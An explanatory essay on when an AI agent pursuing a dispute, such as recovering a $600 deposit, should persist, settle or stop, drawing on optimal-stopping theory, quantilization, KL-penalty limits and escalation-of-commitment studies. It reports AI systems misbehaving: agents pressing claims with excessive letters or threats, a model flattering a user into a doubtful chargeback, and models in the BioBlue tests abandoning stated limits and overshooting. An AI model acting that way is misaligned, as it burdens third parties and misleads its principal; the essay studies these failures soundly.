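# When an Autonomous Agent Should Drop, Settle or Escalate a Dispute

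## What it means for an agent to be in a dispute

An AI agent is a software system that pursues an objective over many steps by using tools, for example to send email, fill in web forms or run code. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Many objectives, such as fixing a bug or tidying a calendar, meet no opposition. Others require something from another party, such as a refund or a maintainer's consent to change a code library. When that party refuses, the agent is in a dispute and has to decide whether to continue, settle, drop the matter or escalate to stronger means.

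Ordinary consumers can now put an agent in that position. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced in December 2026 that the company's personal agents were opening to Plus subscribers worldwide. In one of its everyday examples, an agent notices a television on sale for $300 less than its owner paid, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves, but the example ends before the shop answers.

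### A $600 deposit

Suppose a customer pays a $600 deposit to book a hall for a party, then cancels. Under the contract, the deposit is refundable if the customer cancels at least thirty days before the event. The company received the written cancellation twenty-eight days before, but the customer remembers phoning the week before that. The customer tells a personal agent to get the deposit back. The agent can use email, a web browser and the customer's card account. It writes to the company, which replies that the notice came too late and that it will keep the money.

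The customer is the principal, and the company is the counterparty, or opposing party. Third parties include the card issuer that could reverse the charge, the small-claims court that could hear the case, and the people who read online reviews of the hall. They have no share in the $600, but the way the agent pursues it will burden some of them.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) traces the steps by which people get into a dispute. Somebody perceives an injury (naming), holds another party responsible for it (blaming) and asks that party for a remedy (claiming). The claim becomes a dispute when the other party rejects it in whole or in part. A compromise offer counts as a partial rejection, and delay counts as a rejection if the claimant takes it for resistance. So the customer would have been in a dispute even if the company had ignored the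 email for three weeks or offered $200. An agent that takes silence for a delivery failure can miss this and send the message again, when it should be asking what the silence means.

### When the obstacle can answer back

An objective is contested when someone else has a reason to refuse it and some power to do so. An objective can be hard without being contested. Suppose an agent is seeking a $600 refund, and the company's refund form crashes whenever the agent submits it. The crash doesn't depend on the money or on the agent's earlier attempts, so the sensible response is a workaround, such as another browser or a phone call. The company, however, has an interest in keeping the money and remembers the agent's earlier attempts.

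Felstiner and colleagues call disputes "reactive by definition". A company that has read nine letters may be more willing to pay when the tenth arrives, or less willing, or it may have stopped reading. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, reports from her work as a consumer advocate that travel companies often ignore AI-written complaints full of legal threats, and that customers who send them risk being blacklisted. Her evidence comes from one columnist's caseload and gives no rate, but it shows that pressing harder can lower the chance of success, whereas resubmitting a crashing web form does not. Some counterparties will not deal with an agent at all. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms.

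The counterparty may also be right. One of Couch-Friedman's cases concerns a passenger who bought a $25,000 ring on the first night of a cruise and regretted it once she was home. She described the sale to Anthropic's model Claude, which told her that she had overpaid and was a victim of predatory sales practices, and advised her to dispute the card charge at once, even though she had the ring. Couch-Friedman points out that regret is not a ground for undoing a signed contract. If regret was her only complaint, the shop would have been right to refuse a refund, and pressing the dispute further would have meant pursuing money she had no claim to. Couch-Friedman puts some of the blame on how the passenger framed her question. A personal agent is in the same position as Claude was, because it hears the story first, and often only, from its principal.

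In the deposit case, the refusal includes a claim the agent can check, that the notice came two days late. The agent can look for the phone call in the customer's call log and read what the contract says about notice by phone. If the call never happened, or does not count, the company has a right to keep the money and the matter is probably over. The agent should not handle the refusal like the crashing form, for instance by writing to a second employee and hoping she has not seen the first one's answer.

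Even so, not every refusal is honest. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) notes that some governments tolerate or even deliberately maintain paperwork that keeps people from claiming benefits. A company that holds deposits has a similar motive to refuse at first and see who asks again. Felstiner and colleagues thought it possible that people pursue too few of the wrongs done to them. A refusal is therefore evidence about the merits of a claim, but the strength of that evidence depends on the reasons given.

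### Four choices, and two things called escalation

Once the agent has read the refusal, it has four choices. It can continue by the same means, such as a second email with the call log attached. It can escalate by disputing the charge with the card issuer, filing in small-claims court or threatening a bad review. It can settle, perhaps for $300 or a credit towards another date. Or it can abandon the claim and tell the customer so. Asking the customer what to do is often wise, but the customer then faces the same four choices.

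Researchers and lawyers use "escalation" to mean two different things. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it, even though its prospects alone would not justify doing so. Escalation of means is switching to a stronger way of pursuing the same objective.

An agent can escalate its commitment to a dispute without using stronger means, and it can use stronger means without escalating its commitment. Suppose the agent has found no trace of the phone call, the company has stopped answering, and the agent is drafting a fourteenth polite email because it doesn't want the first thirteen to go to waste. That is escalation of commitment, even though the agent has never done anything stronger than ask. Suppose instead that after the first refusal the agent finds the call in the log, thirty-five days ahead, along with a clause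 that accepts notice by phone. The company still refuses, so the agent, with the customer's approval, files in small-claims court for a modest fee. This is a much stronger step, but past effort plays no part in the decision. One way to check for escalation of commitment is to consider what a second agent would do if it took over the file today with the same facts and no past effort of its own. It would also file the claim, but it would not write the fourteenth email.

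Fixing an agent's tendency to persist too long does little to fix its tendency to make threats, and vice versa. An agent that completely ignores what it has already put into a dispute could still threaten the other party in its first message if threats looked effective. Limiting what the agent may threaten would not stop it from sending a fourteenth email about the same dispute.

### What the agent is made of

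By itself, a language model only takes in text and produces text. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it becomes an agent only when the infrastructure around it supplies at least a memory and some tools. Engineers call that infrastructure the harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness.

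*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes the loop in which the model and the harness work together. The harness assembles the record so far and sends it to the model, which outputs either a tool request or a final delivery. If the output is a tool request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. A final delivery ends the loop. In the deposit case, the record begins with the customer's instruction. The model requests an email, and the harness sends it and adds the company's refusal to the record. The model then reads the instruction, its email and the refusal together before it produces the next step.

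By the fourteenth email, that record consists largely of the agent's own efforts. Experiments are needed to show whether a long history of effort pulls a model towards more of it. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses often summarise or drop the older parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps a complete log outside the model, because it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. In a dispute, one such detail is likely to be the company's explanation. If a summary kept "recover the $600" but left out that explanation, the agent would still pursue the refund without knowing why the company had objected.

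Who decides when to stop? Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, divide the job. The agent decides whether to continue, ask for information, check its progress or stop, while the harness determines when execution may stop. In practice much of the weight falls on the model. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all of them built for programming, and the differences are large:

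| Harness | What ends a run | What catches a stuck run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Codex | the model ends its turn | no automatic check |
| Pi | the model stops calling tools; no cap on turns | nothing, by design |
| OpenCode | the model stops calling tools; no default cap | three identical tool calls in a row bring up a question to the user |
| Gemini CLI | the model ends its turn, or 100 turns by default | five identical tool calls abort the run; a model also reviews it at intervals after thirty turns |
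| Hermes | a final answer, or 90 rounds by default | warnings after repeated identical failures |

Hermes also guards against stopping too early by overruling a final answer if the model has changed code without checking the result. The repetition checks detect only identical actions, so fourteen differently worded letters to the same company would pass them all. Only the periodic review in Gemini CLI has much chance of detecting that kind of repetition.

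### Nobody gets tired

Felstiner and colleagues observed that only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes, and that most of the rest drop out at the early stages. Tedium is one reason. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* quotes Megan Roszak, a business owner and mother of twins, who used to let online returns go because they were "going to be annoying". She had an agent handle them and got $250 back. Schmitz and colleagues list rejections, follow-up calls and checking the status of a case among the burdens that agents can take over, all of which wear people down.

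Money is another reason. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes how litigation costs can force the party with the higher costs to accept a reduced settlement, and suggests that AI legal help could narrow the gap. An agent that drafts its own letters avoids a lawyer's bill for them. Computing still costs money and court fees don't change, but sending one more email costs the agent's side almost nothing, while the company still has to pay an employee's hourly wage to answer it.

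Models sometimes quit for reasons that look a little like weariness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it neared the limit of the text it could take in, which engineers nicknamed "context anxiety". The later Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this. Some developers instead try to keep agents working, and an Anthropic post on harnesses for long-running work mentions scripts for this purpose. How long an agent persists in a dispute therefore depends on its training and its harness, while a person's persistence depends partly on how the dispute is going and how much more of it they can stand.

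That human limit stopped good claims along with bad ones. Roszak was presumably due her $250. But the limit also protected courts and offices from claims not worth anyone's time. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases, across eleven jurisdictions, in which officials or other credible sources attribute surging demand on government services to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Claimants there contest denials more often because it has become easy, and there is no evidence that their chance of success has risen. The dataset cannot establish that AI caused the surges. In almost all the cases, people used a model to write the text and did the rest by hand. Agents that also file the papers and answer the rejections would remove much of the remaining effort.

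### Stopping too late and stopping too early

An agent that lacks the human reasons for stopping a dispute needs other reasons to stop. It can err by continuing when the next step is no longer worth taking, or by dropping an objective that another reasonable step would probably have achieved.

Agents already stop too late on some tasks and too early on others, even when nobody opposes them. *Termination Lag* (2026) counts the steps coding agents take after their fix first passes the benchmark's tests. Recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, keep working past that point, and in some runs the extra work breaks a correct fix. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) documents agents stopping too early. On AutoLab, a benchmark that gives agents a fixed budget to keep improving a result, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the budget. Agents tended to stop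 just after submitting a result, whether or not it improved on their earlier ones. The last submission before stopping was a new best only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on a second benchmark.

Training can shift a model from giving up too soon to persisting too long. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained at different horizon lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. The 4K model gave up too soon. The 16K model was the best at recovering from setbacks, but on easier tasks it would write a working script and then break it while fixing a trivial formatting flaw. On one text-editor task it succeeded in three of eight attempts, while the 8K model succeeded in five and took little more than half as many rounds. Eight attempts is a small sample, but successful runs in general also grew longer at the longer horizon.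 The same persistence produced both the recoveries and the damage, so telling an agent to persist more, or to persist less, mostly replaces one error with the other.

In a dispute, the two errors also harm different people. If the agent stops too late, it burdens the company's staff, perhaps a court, and the customer, whose name is on all fourteen emails. If it stops too early, only the customer is harmed, and loses $600. The second error is much harder to notice, because nobody complains about it and the customer receives only a polite note that the company declined. That note reads the same whether the claim was hopeless or needed just one phone record to succeed.

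## Stopping rules: when going on is worth its cost

An agent uses a stopping rule to decide, from what it knows so far, whether to take another step or stop. *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a textbook, traces the mathematics to Abraham Wald's work in statistics, where the question was whether to pay for one more observation or decide from the evidence already collected. An agent that has just read a refusal faces the same kind of decision.

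The agent compares the value of stopping with the value of going on. Stopping is worth whatever the agent's side has at that point, which is zero if the company has offered nothing. Going on is worth the expected value of the position after the next step, assuming the agent chooses sensibly from there, minus the cost of the step. If the company has offered nothing, the agent should therefore continue when that expected value exceeds the cost of the step.

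Researchers already apply this comparison to smaller decisions by language models. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) trains a controller that decides when a model should stop reasoning and answer. Each possible stopping point scores 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for every token (a short unit of text) used so far. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which studies agents deciding whether to acquire more tools, proves that the choice should depend on the average gain or loss from continuing, with each outcome weighted by its size. A step that will probably fail can therefore still be worth taking. For example, a letter that fails 85% of the time is worth sending if success would bring in ten times its cost.

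### The deposit, letter by letter

Suppose the agent trying to recover the $600 deposit thinks there is an even chance that the company is the kind that pays if pressed. If so, each letter succeeds with probability 0.3; otherwise, no letter ever will. Each letter costs $60, including computing, time and goodwill.

Suppose that in 50 of 100 disputes like this one the company would pay if pressed, and that in 15 of those it pays after the first letter. That leaves 85 disputes, and the company would still pay in 35 of them. One refusal therefore lowers the chance that this company will pay if pressed from 50% to 41%, and each further refusal lowers it again.

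| Letter | Chance that the company pays if pressed | Chance that this letter succeeds | Expected value of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15% | $90 |
| 2 | 41% | 12% | $74 |
| 3 | 33% | 10% | $59 |
| 4 | 26% | 8% | $46 |

The agent should send up to two letters and stop if both fail. This plan recovers the deposit about a quarter of the time and gains $42 on average after costs. An agent prepared to send fourteen would recover the deposit almost half the time but lose $221 on average.

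By the time the agent considers the third letter, it has spent $120. If it stops, its side is down $120. If it sends the letter and then stops, its side is down $120 plus $60 for the letter, minus the $59 the letter brings in on average. The $120 is in both totals, so it cannot change which is better. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of the same textbook, includes past costs in its formulas as the number of observations times the price of each, and they cancel in the same way, leaving only the price of the next observation.

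The failed letters still matter as evidence, because they cut the chance of a payment from 50% to 33%. Earlier work can also make the next step cheaper. If the third letter costs $20 instead of $60 because the agent already has a draft that needs only a new date, it is worth sending. The agent can use both facts without giving any weight to the $120 already spent.

### Looking one step ahead

The table compares each letter's cost with what that letter alone might win, ignoring anything that could come afterwards. This shortcut is called one-step look-ahead. It gives the right answer here because every refusal makes the next letter less promising, so once one letter isn't worth sending, no later letter will be.

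Chow and Robbins named this condition in 1961. A stopping problem is monotone if, once one-step look-ahead favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later stage, whatever happens in between. In a monotone problem with a last possible step, one-step look-ahead is optimal, and the proof works backwards. Suppose the agent may send at most ten letters and the third, considered on its own, is not worth its cost. Then no later letter is worth its cost on its own either, so an agent that reached the tenth would not send it. Since nothing valuable can follow the ninth letter, the agent would not send that one either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier letter, back to the third. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) restates the theorem for problems with and without a final step. Those without one must also meet the condition that a very distant deadline would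 make almost no difference, which holds when the prize is at most $600 and every letter costs $60.

Outside the monotone case, one-step look-ahead can err only by stopping too early. If it favours another step, then taking that step and stopping beats stopping now, so continuing must be right. In the textbook's simplest example, the reward is 1 for stopping at once, 0 after one step and 2 after two. One-step look-ahead stops at once, because it compares only the 1 with the 0. An agent would face the same problem with a complaints department that ignores two letters and passes the third to a manager with authority to pay.

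Looking two steps ahead doesn't always fix this. In one of the textbook's statistical examples, one-step and two-step look-ahead both lead to collecting no data, but taking one observation and then possibly continuing to the forty-first does better than stopping immediately.

### A step that wins nothing by itself

Suppose that after two failed letters, the agent could ask the phone company for the customer's call records, at a total cost of $100. The records recover no money themselves, but with probability 0.3 they provide proof that the customer cancelled in time, which makes the next $60 letter certain to succeed.

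The request is the right decision even though it costs $100 and has only a 30% chance of finding proof. Proof would leave the customer $540 ahead after paying for the letter, so the request is worth 0.3 × $540 = $162, or $62 more than it costs. An agent using one-step look-ahead would reject the request because it wins nothing by itself. The agent would also reject a third letter without the proof, so it would give up.

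The request's value is an example of option value, the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. The agent benefits because it can act differently depending on the answer, even though it can't expect the answer to raise its estimate of the chance of proof. That estimate is 30% beforehand and will be either 100% or zero afterwards, which still averages 30%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes this point about language-model agents that must decide when to pay for help, and compares it to the stock market, where an option has value even if the share price is as likely to fall as to rise. An agent following a short-sighted rule asks for help too readily, because the rule ignores the chance that a little more work would settle the question for less. The paper's optimal rule works backwards from the last possible step, comparing the cost of asking at each step with the expected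 cost of continuing.

Option value also counts against steps that close off other choices. The economists Dixit and Pindyck built their theory of investment around this. A firm that builds a factory today loses the chance to wait and see whether demand holds up, so the factory has to cover the value of waiting as well as its own cost. In the deposit case, a hostile letter might end any prospect of a credit towards another date, so its expected gain should exceed its $60 cost by at least the value of that prospect.

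### Choosing what to try first

When an agent has several things to try, it must decide what order to try them in and when to stop. Weitzman solved a version of this problem, now known as Pandora's box, in 1979. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize. The searcher knows what each box costs to open and the odds for its prize, but can keep only the best prize found.

Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) defines this as the prize already in hand at which the expected gain from finding a better one in the box equals the cost of opening it. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) divides the rest of the solution into two rules. The searcher always opens the unopened box with the highest reservation value next, and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation values of all the unopened boxes.

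The reservation value *z* of the first letter solves 60 = 0.15 × (600 − *z*), so it is $200. If the company had already offered $200 and would keep the offer open, the agent would be indifferent between sending the letter and not sending it. The next letter's reservation value drops to $114 after one failure and minus $8 after two, so after two failures the agent stops even if it has no offer. For the records request and the letter that would follow it, the equation is 100 = 0.3 × (540 − *z*), and the reservation value is $207.

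The agent should therefore request the records before it writes at all. If the records say nothing about how willing the company is to pay without proof, the possible orders compare as follows:

| Plan | Average value after costs |
|---|---|
| Records request, then up to two letters | $91.40 |
| One letter, then the request, then another letter | $91.10 |
| Two letters, then the request | $88.19 |
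| Two letters, no request | $42.00 |

Getting the order slightly wrong costs little, whereas leaving out the request costs more than half the value of the dispute.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* gives an example of a box that should be opened after its rival even though it has a higher average prize, a lower cost and less risk. The order follows from each box's reservation value, which depends on how good the prize might be, since the searcher can leave a bad prize behind.

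Disputes differ from Weitzman's setting in three ways. The letter relying on the proof cannot come before the request, and *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) extends the solution to boxes that must be opened in sequence. Weitzman also assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, while a refused letter suggests that the next is less likely to succeed. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) studies a version that updates the odds and recalculates the reservation values after each opening, as we did when the letters went from $200 to $114. A harder problem is that a company may withdraw its offer, whereas the prize in an opened box remains available.

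### Which costs count

Producing an email costs the agent's side almost nothing, so most of the $60 must come from elsewhere. Suppose the $60 consists of $1 of computing, $25 of the customer's time spent answering the agent's questions, $14 of damage to the customer's standing with a company they may want to deal with again, and $20 of staff time at the company. How many emails are worth sending depends heavily on which of these the agent counts.

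| Costs the agent counts | Cost per letter | Letters before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $1 | 15 |
| Computing, the customer's time and reputation | $40 | 4 |
| All of these and the company's staff time | $60 | 2 |

An agent that sends fifteen letters to a company that has no intention of paying may be applying the stopping rule correctly but counting the wrong costs.

The agent works for the customer, so its calculation should include the customer's time and reputation, which are easy to underestimate. The harm to reputation probably isn't the same $14 for every letter. Couch-Friedman warns that a letter can get a customer blacklisted, and that letter would do far more harm than the ones before it. If the harm per letter rises, that is a reason to stop earlier.

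Whether the company's burden should count is more debatable. Its staff time costs money, and if the agent ignores that, nobody on the customer's side will consider it. But a company that wrongly keeps a deposit has brought the letters on itself. And if agents gave staff time full weight, a company could discourage valid claims by making its complaints procedure more laborious for staff. A reasonable compromise is to discount the burden by the chance that the company is in the wrong. At half weight, a letter costs $50 and the agent sends three. Courts and card issuers had no part in the refusal, so their costs should count in full, and a filing fee may cover only some of them.

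### Nothing to weigh against winning

If the agent has no costs to weigh and aims only to make recovery of the deposit as likely as possible, it never has a reason to stop. After fourteen refusals, another letter still has about a 0.2% chance of success, which is better than no chance, so the agent sends it. The same holds after the fiftieth refusal, because the odds shrink with each letter but never reach zero.

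Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrated the problem by imagining Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom from *Fantasia* programmed to fill a cauldron. The broom gets no extra reward for overfilling the cauldron. But even when it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it can always use spare resources to become a little surer, for example by fetching more water in case of a leak. An agent that maximises only its chance of recovering a deposit has the same problem after it wins. The company might reverse the payment, so the agent always has some reason to ask for another written confirmation.

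Soares identified two faults in the broom's program. It maximizes the probability of success, and its objective leaves out other things Mickey cares about. Adding a penalty to the objective gives the agent a reason to stop, but only the penalties someone remembered to include will restrain it. If the customer penalizes computing use but forgets about reputation, the agent will limit its token use and ignore any loss of goodwill.

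### Limiting how hard an agent tries

Since no list of downsides will be complete, some researchers have tried to limit the optimisation itself. The oldest idea is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent with a target of nine paperclips, which meets its target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. It doesn't need to make more or recount the ones it has.

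An agent content with a 25% chance of recovering the deposit would plan two letters and stop. But if the customer asks for a 50% chance and letters are the only means, no finite plan is good enough, because more letters bring the total chance ever closer to 50% without reaching it. Satisficing limits how much the agent tries to achieve, but not the resources it uses in trying.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* raises another objection to satisficing. Maximising is one way of doing well enough, so nothing stops a satisficer from turning itself into a maximiser or building one. Similarly, if a threat and a polite letter would both meet the target in an everyday dispute, a satisficer has no reason to prefer the letter.

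Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilization as a more precise alternative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what people tend to do in the situation. It ranks those actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction, say the top 10%. Even without a list of forbidden acts, this makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was among people, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. If one customer in 10,000 would send a forged document, a quantilizer set at 10% would do so at most once in 1,000 disputes.

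Quantilizing does require a suitable distribution, and Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose that in a dispute only one customer in ten writes again after any given refusal, and the agent ranks actions only by the chance of winning. Writing again always ranks above giving up, so it fills the top 10%. An agent that quantilizes afresh after each refusal will therefore write every time, even a fourteenth letter that practically no customer would send. It would do much better by choosing a whole plan at the start. Nine in ten of the customers who write again do so only once, so the agent would usually send one more letter and stop. But an agent has to revise its plan when the company replies, and each new choice weakens the guarantee.

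Developers use a related method to train language models, rewarding the model for good results but penalising it for straying too far from a base model that predicts what people would write. The usual measure of distance, KL divergence, is roughly how much evidence the model's actions give that they came from the trained model rather than the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail because the base model only imitates the people developers trust, and in an unfamiliar situation a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions those people would never take.

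Suppose a trusted negotiator never makes threats, but an imitation of her makes them once in a thousand letters because it has never seen how she behaves after a fourteenth refusal. An agent identical to the imitation incurs no penalty for departing from this base model, yet it makes threats that she never would. Training for results can then make the threats more common. Cohen and colleagues prove that once something unprecedented happens, an agent can pursue its reward almost without restraint and remain fairly close to the base model. How close depends on how simple the goal and the event are to describe. With more examples of trusted people's behaviour, developers can safely allow a greater distance from the base model, but that safe distance grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral, and found signs of the predicted effect, though nothing catastrophic.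 Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the trusted person would do. The exact version needs too much computation to run, so the remedy's practical value depends on approximations that nobody had tested at the time.

### Models that lose sight of a limit

These proposals assume that a designer can build a limit into an agent's objective. A language model usually gets its objective in words, and may not keep to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with four simple simulations, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each of 100 steps, the model received its instructions, the full history and its latest rewards, then replied with one or two numbers. Each model played every simulation ten times.

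In one simulation, two models each had to hold a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down, and both mostly succeeded. When they had to manage two independent quantities, both sometimes drove one far past its target, even though large overshoots brought penalties that grew with their size. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept adding larger amounts, from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99. The target was 100, and the quantity ended almost 11,000 above it. In another run, it behaved sensibly for 41 steps before it began to overshoot.

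Another simulation rewarded the model for building up two totals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for letting them drift apart. The model had ten units to divide at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split them fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 to the end it put all ten into the same total. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover after such a switch. An explicit reminder to balance the two totals helped considerably, but some runs still failed.

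This is weak evidence about how often a current agent would do the same. Both models were small and date from 2024, some runs went well throughout, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose report selected examples without overall failure rates. The simulations also had no opponent. They do show that a model can understand a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then abandon it with plenty of room left in its memory, so good decisions early in a dispute would not guarantee good ones later.

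The cause is uncertain, but the models may have been copying the pattern of their own recent actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that training simply adds different rewards together, so that enough of one can make up for any shortage of another, and putting everything into one objective is often a good strategy. They suggest training with concave utility functions, under which each extra unit of something adds less to the score than the last, so that a balance scores best. Three Laws, the research collective through which Pihlakas works, published an agenda for such training in December 2025. In a dispute, a slightly better chance of $600 could then not make up for unlimited use of the customer's time. Someone would still have to decide to include the customer's time as an objective.

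### Fixed caps

A cap, such as two letters, 100 turns or $120, is a much cruder stopping rule because it ignores what the agent learns along the way. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026), which concerns how long a model should reason, shows that when the value of another step depends on the situation reached, the best stopping rule must depend on it too. A cap of two letters happens to match the best plan when the agent can only send letters. But if the agent sends two letters, then requests the records and finds the proof, the cap forbids a third letter that would cost $60 and is certain to recover $600.

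The optimal rule, however, is only as good as the estimates it uses. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-$N$ for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) deals with this problem in a simpler setting. A common way to improve a model's output is to generate a fixed number of answers and keep the best. Weitzman's rule can instead be used to stop once an answer is good enough that another isn't worth generating, but it requires knowing the odds of getting a better answer, which are unknown at the start.

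A wrong estimate can be expensive in a dispute. Suppose the agent believes there is a 90% chance that the company is one that pays if pressed. Each letter still costs $60 and has a 0.3 probability of succeeding at such a company. Because the agent starts out so confident, it stops only after nine refusals. The table gives the average result after costs if the agent's estimate is right, and if the true chance is 10%.

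| Stopping rule | True chance 90% | True chance 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own calculation, up to nine letters | +$291 | −$448 |
| The same calculation with a cap of four letters | +$250 | −$186 |
| The same calculation with a cap of two letters | +$172 | −$88 |

The two-letter cap loses the customer $120 when the agent is right and saves $360 when it is wrong. If the agent were this wrong in more than about a quarter of its disputes, the customer would be better off with the cap. The cap limits the damage from overconfidence because it can lose the customer at most $120, whatever the agent believes. If the agent relies on its own calculation instead, overconfidence inflates the estimated value of every letter and slows the learning that should correct it.

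Choosing the cap also requires an estimate, but a developer can base that estimate on the results of many past disputes, and the harness can enforce the cap even if the model stops following its instructions. A looser cap, such as four letters, keeps most of the benefit of the agent's judgement when that judgement is good. It makes no difference to an agent that correctly starts from an even chance, because that agent stops after two letters anyway.

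The unit in which a limit is set also matters. A limit on turns, like Gemini CLI's default of 100, counts reading a contract the same as filing a lawsuit. A limit on messages to the company protects its staff in a way that a limit on the customer's spending does not. If the agent reaches a cap but still calculates that another letter is worth sending, it can show the customer the calculation and ask whether to raise the cap.

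## Escalation of commitment in people

Someone may write a fourteenth letter about the deposit because they have already written thirteen. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to make investment decisions on paper. Other researchers have since given versions of these exercises to language models, so it matters how well the original results have held up.

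### What counts as escalation

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) defines escalation of commitment as sticking with an initial choice while its results get worse. This definition includes people who are right to continue. A stricter one excludes them by counting only people who continue because of what they have already put in.

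Suppose four customers have each received three refusals and are about to write again. Ana has just found the phone record, so her letter is worth sending regardless of the effort she put into the first three. Ben has found nothing, but he is an optimist who has always believed that companies pay in the end. Carla doesn't expect to win but is too stubborn to take no for an answer. Dan thinks his chances are poor and would advise a friend to stop, but he can't bear to have written three letters for nothing. Only Dan is escalating his commitment, because he is the only one who would stop if the first three letters had taken no effort.

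All four look the same from the outside. To pick out Dan, an experimenter has to change what people have already put in without changing their prospects. Many arguments about this research concern experiments that may have changed both.

### Staw's two investments

Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) began this line of research. In its experiment, 240 students at the University of Illinois played the financial officer of a struggling company. Some of them chose which of two divisions would receive an extra $10 million, while others read that another officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, which showed either the chosen division recovering while the other kept declining, or the reverse. Each student then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw measured commitment by how much went to the division chosen earlier.

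Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and 400 American participants recruited online. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants gave to the division chosen first.

| Who chose the division, and how it did | Staw (1976) | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, did badly | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| Someone else's choice, did badly | 9.43 | 6.99 |
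| Own choice, did well | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Someone else's choice, did well | 8.35 | 9.02 |

The students in Staw's experiment gave the most money to a division that they had chosen themselves and that had then done badly. Staw attributed this to self-justification, since putting more money into a failing choice lets people go on believing that it was a good one.

The replication supports only part of this. People again gave more to a division if they had chosen it themselves, by about 0.4 standard deviations. But they gave more to divisions that had done well, the opposite of what Staw found, and the combination of a personal choice and a bad result had no extra effect. People who had chosen a division that then did badly were slower to abandon it than people who had inherited it, but they did not escalate their commitment, since they gave it less than half of the new money.

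Other attempts to reproduce Staw's result have been less successful. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), ran a Polish translation with 365 participants and found that it made no difference who had made the first choice. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. However, the translation left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down reasons for their first decision, and writing reasons may help commit people to a choice. Singer and Singer (1986) used only the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation. Some of their participants cut the failing division's funds and the others split the money about evenly. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) tested for escalation in advertising and product design decisions and found little sign of it in seven comparisons.

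Staw's best-known finding, that people put more into their failures than their successes, has not held up well. A weaker claim, that people are slower to give up on something they chose themselves, has better support, but even that has one large replication in its favour and one against.

### Theatre tickets, ski trips and a plane

In Staw's experiment the company had spent the same $10 million in every case, and only the person responsible varied. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked whether the money itself affects the decision. A sunk cost is one that no later choice can recover, so by the stopping rule it should not influence what people do next.

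Arkes and Blumer ran their best-known experiment at a university theatre's ticket window. They randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket either the normal price of $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. They left out six buyers who had come as couples and counted the ticket stubs of the other 54. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Everyone already had a ticket and the prices had been assigned at random, so a rational theatregoer would have ignored the price when deciding whether to attend.

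The experiment used real money and real behaviour, which is rare in this literature, but its result is fragile. Each group had fewer than twenty people, and the differences were statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer had predicted their direction and used a one-tailed test. People who had paid $13 went no more often than people who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the three groups didn't differ significantly. This fading of the effect does fit later research, which found that people feel less pressure to use something the longer ago they paid for it.

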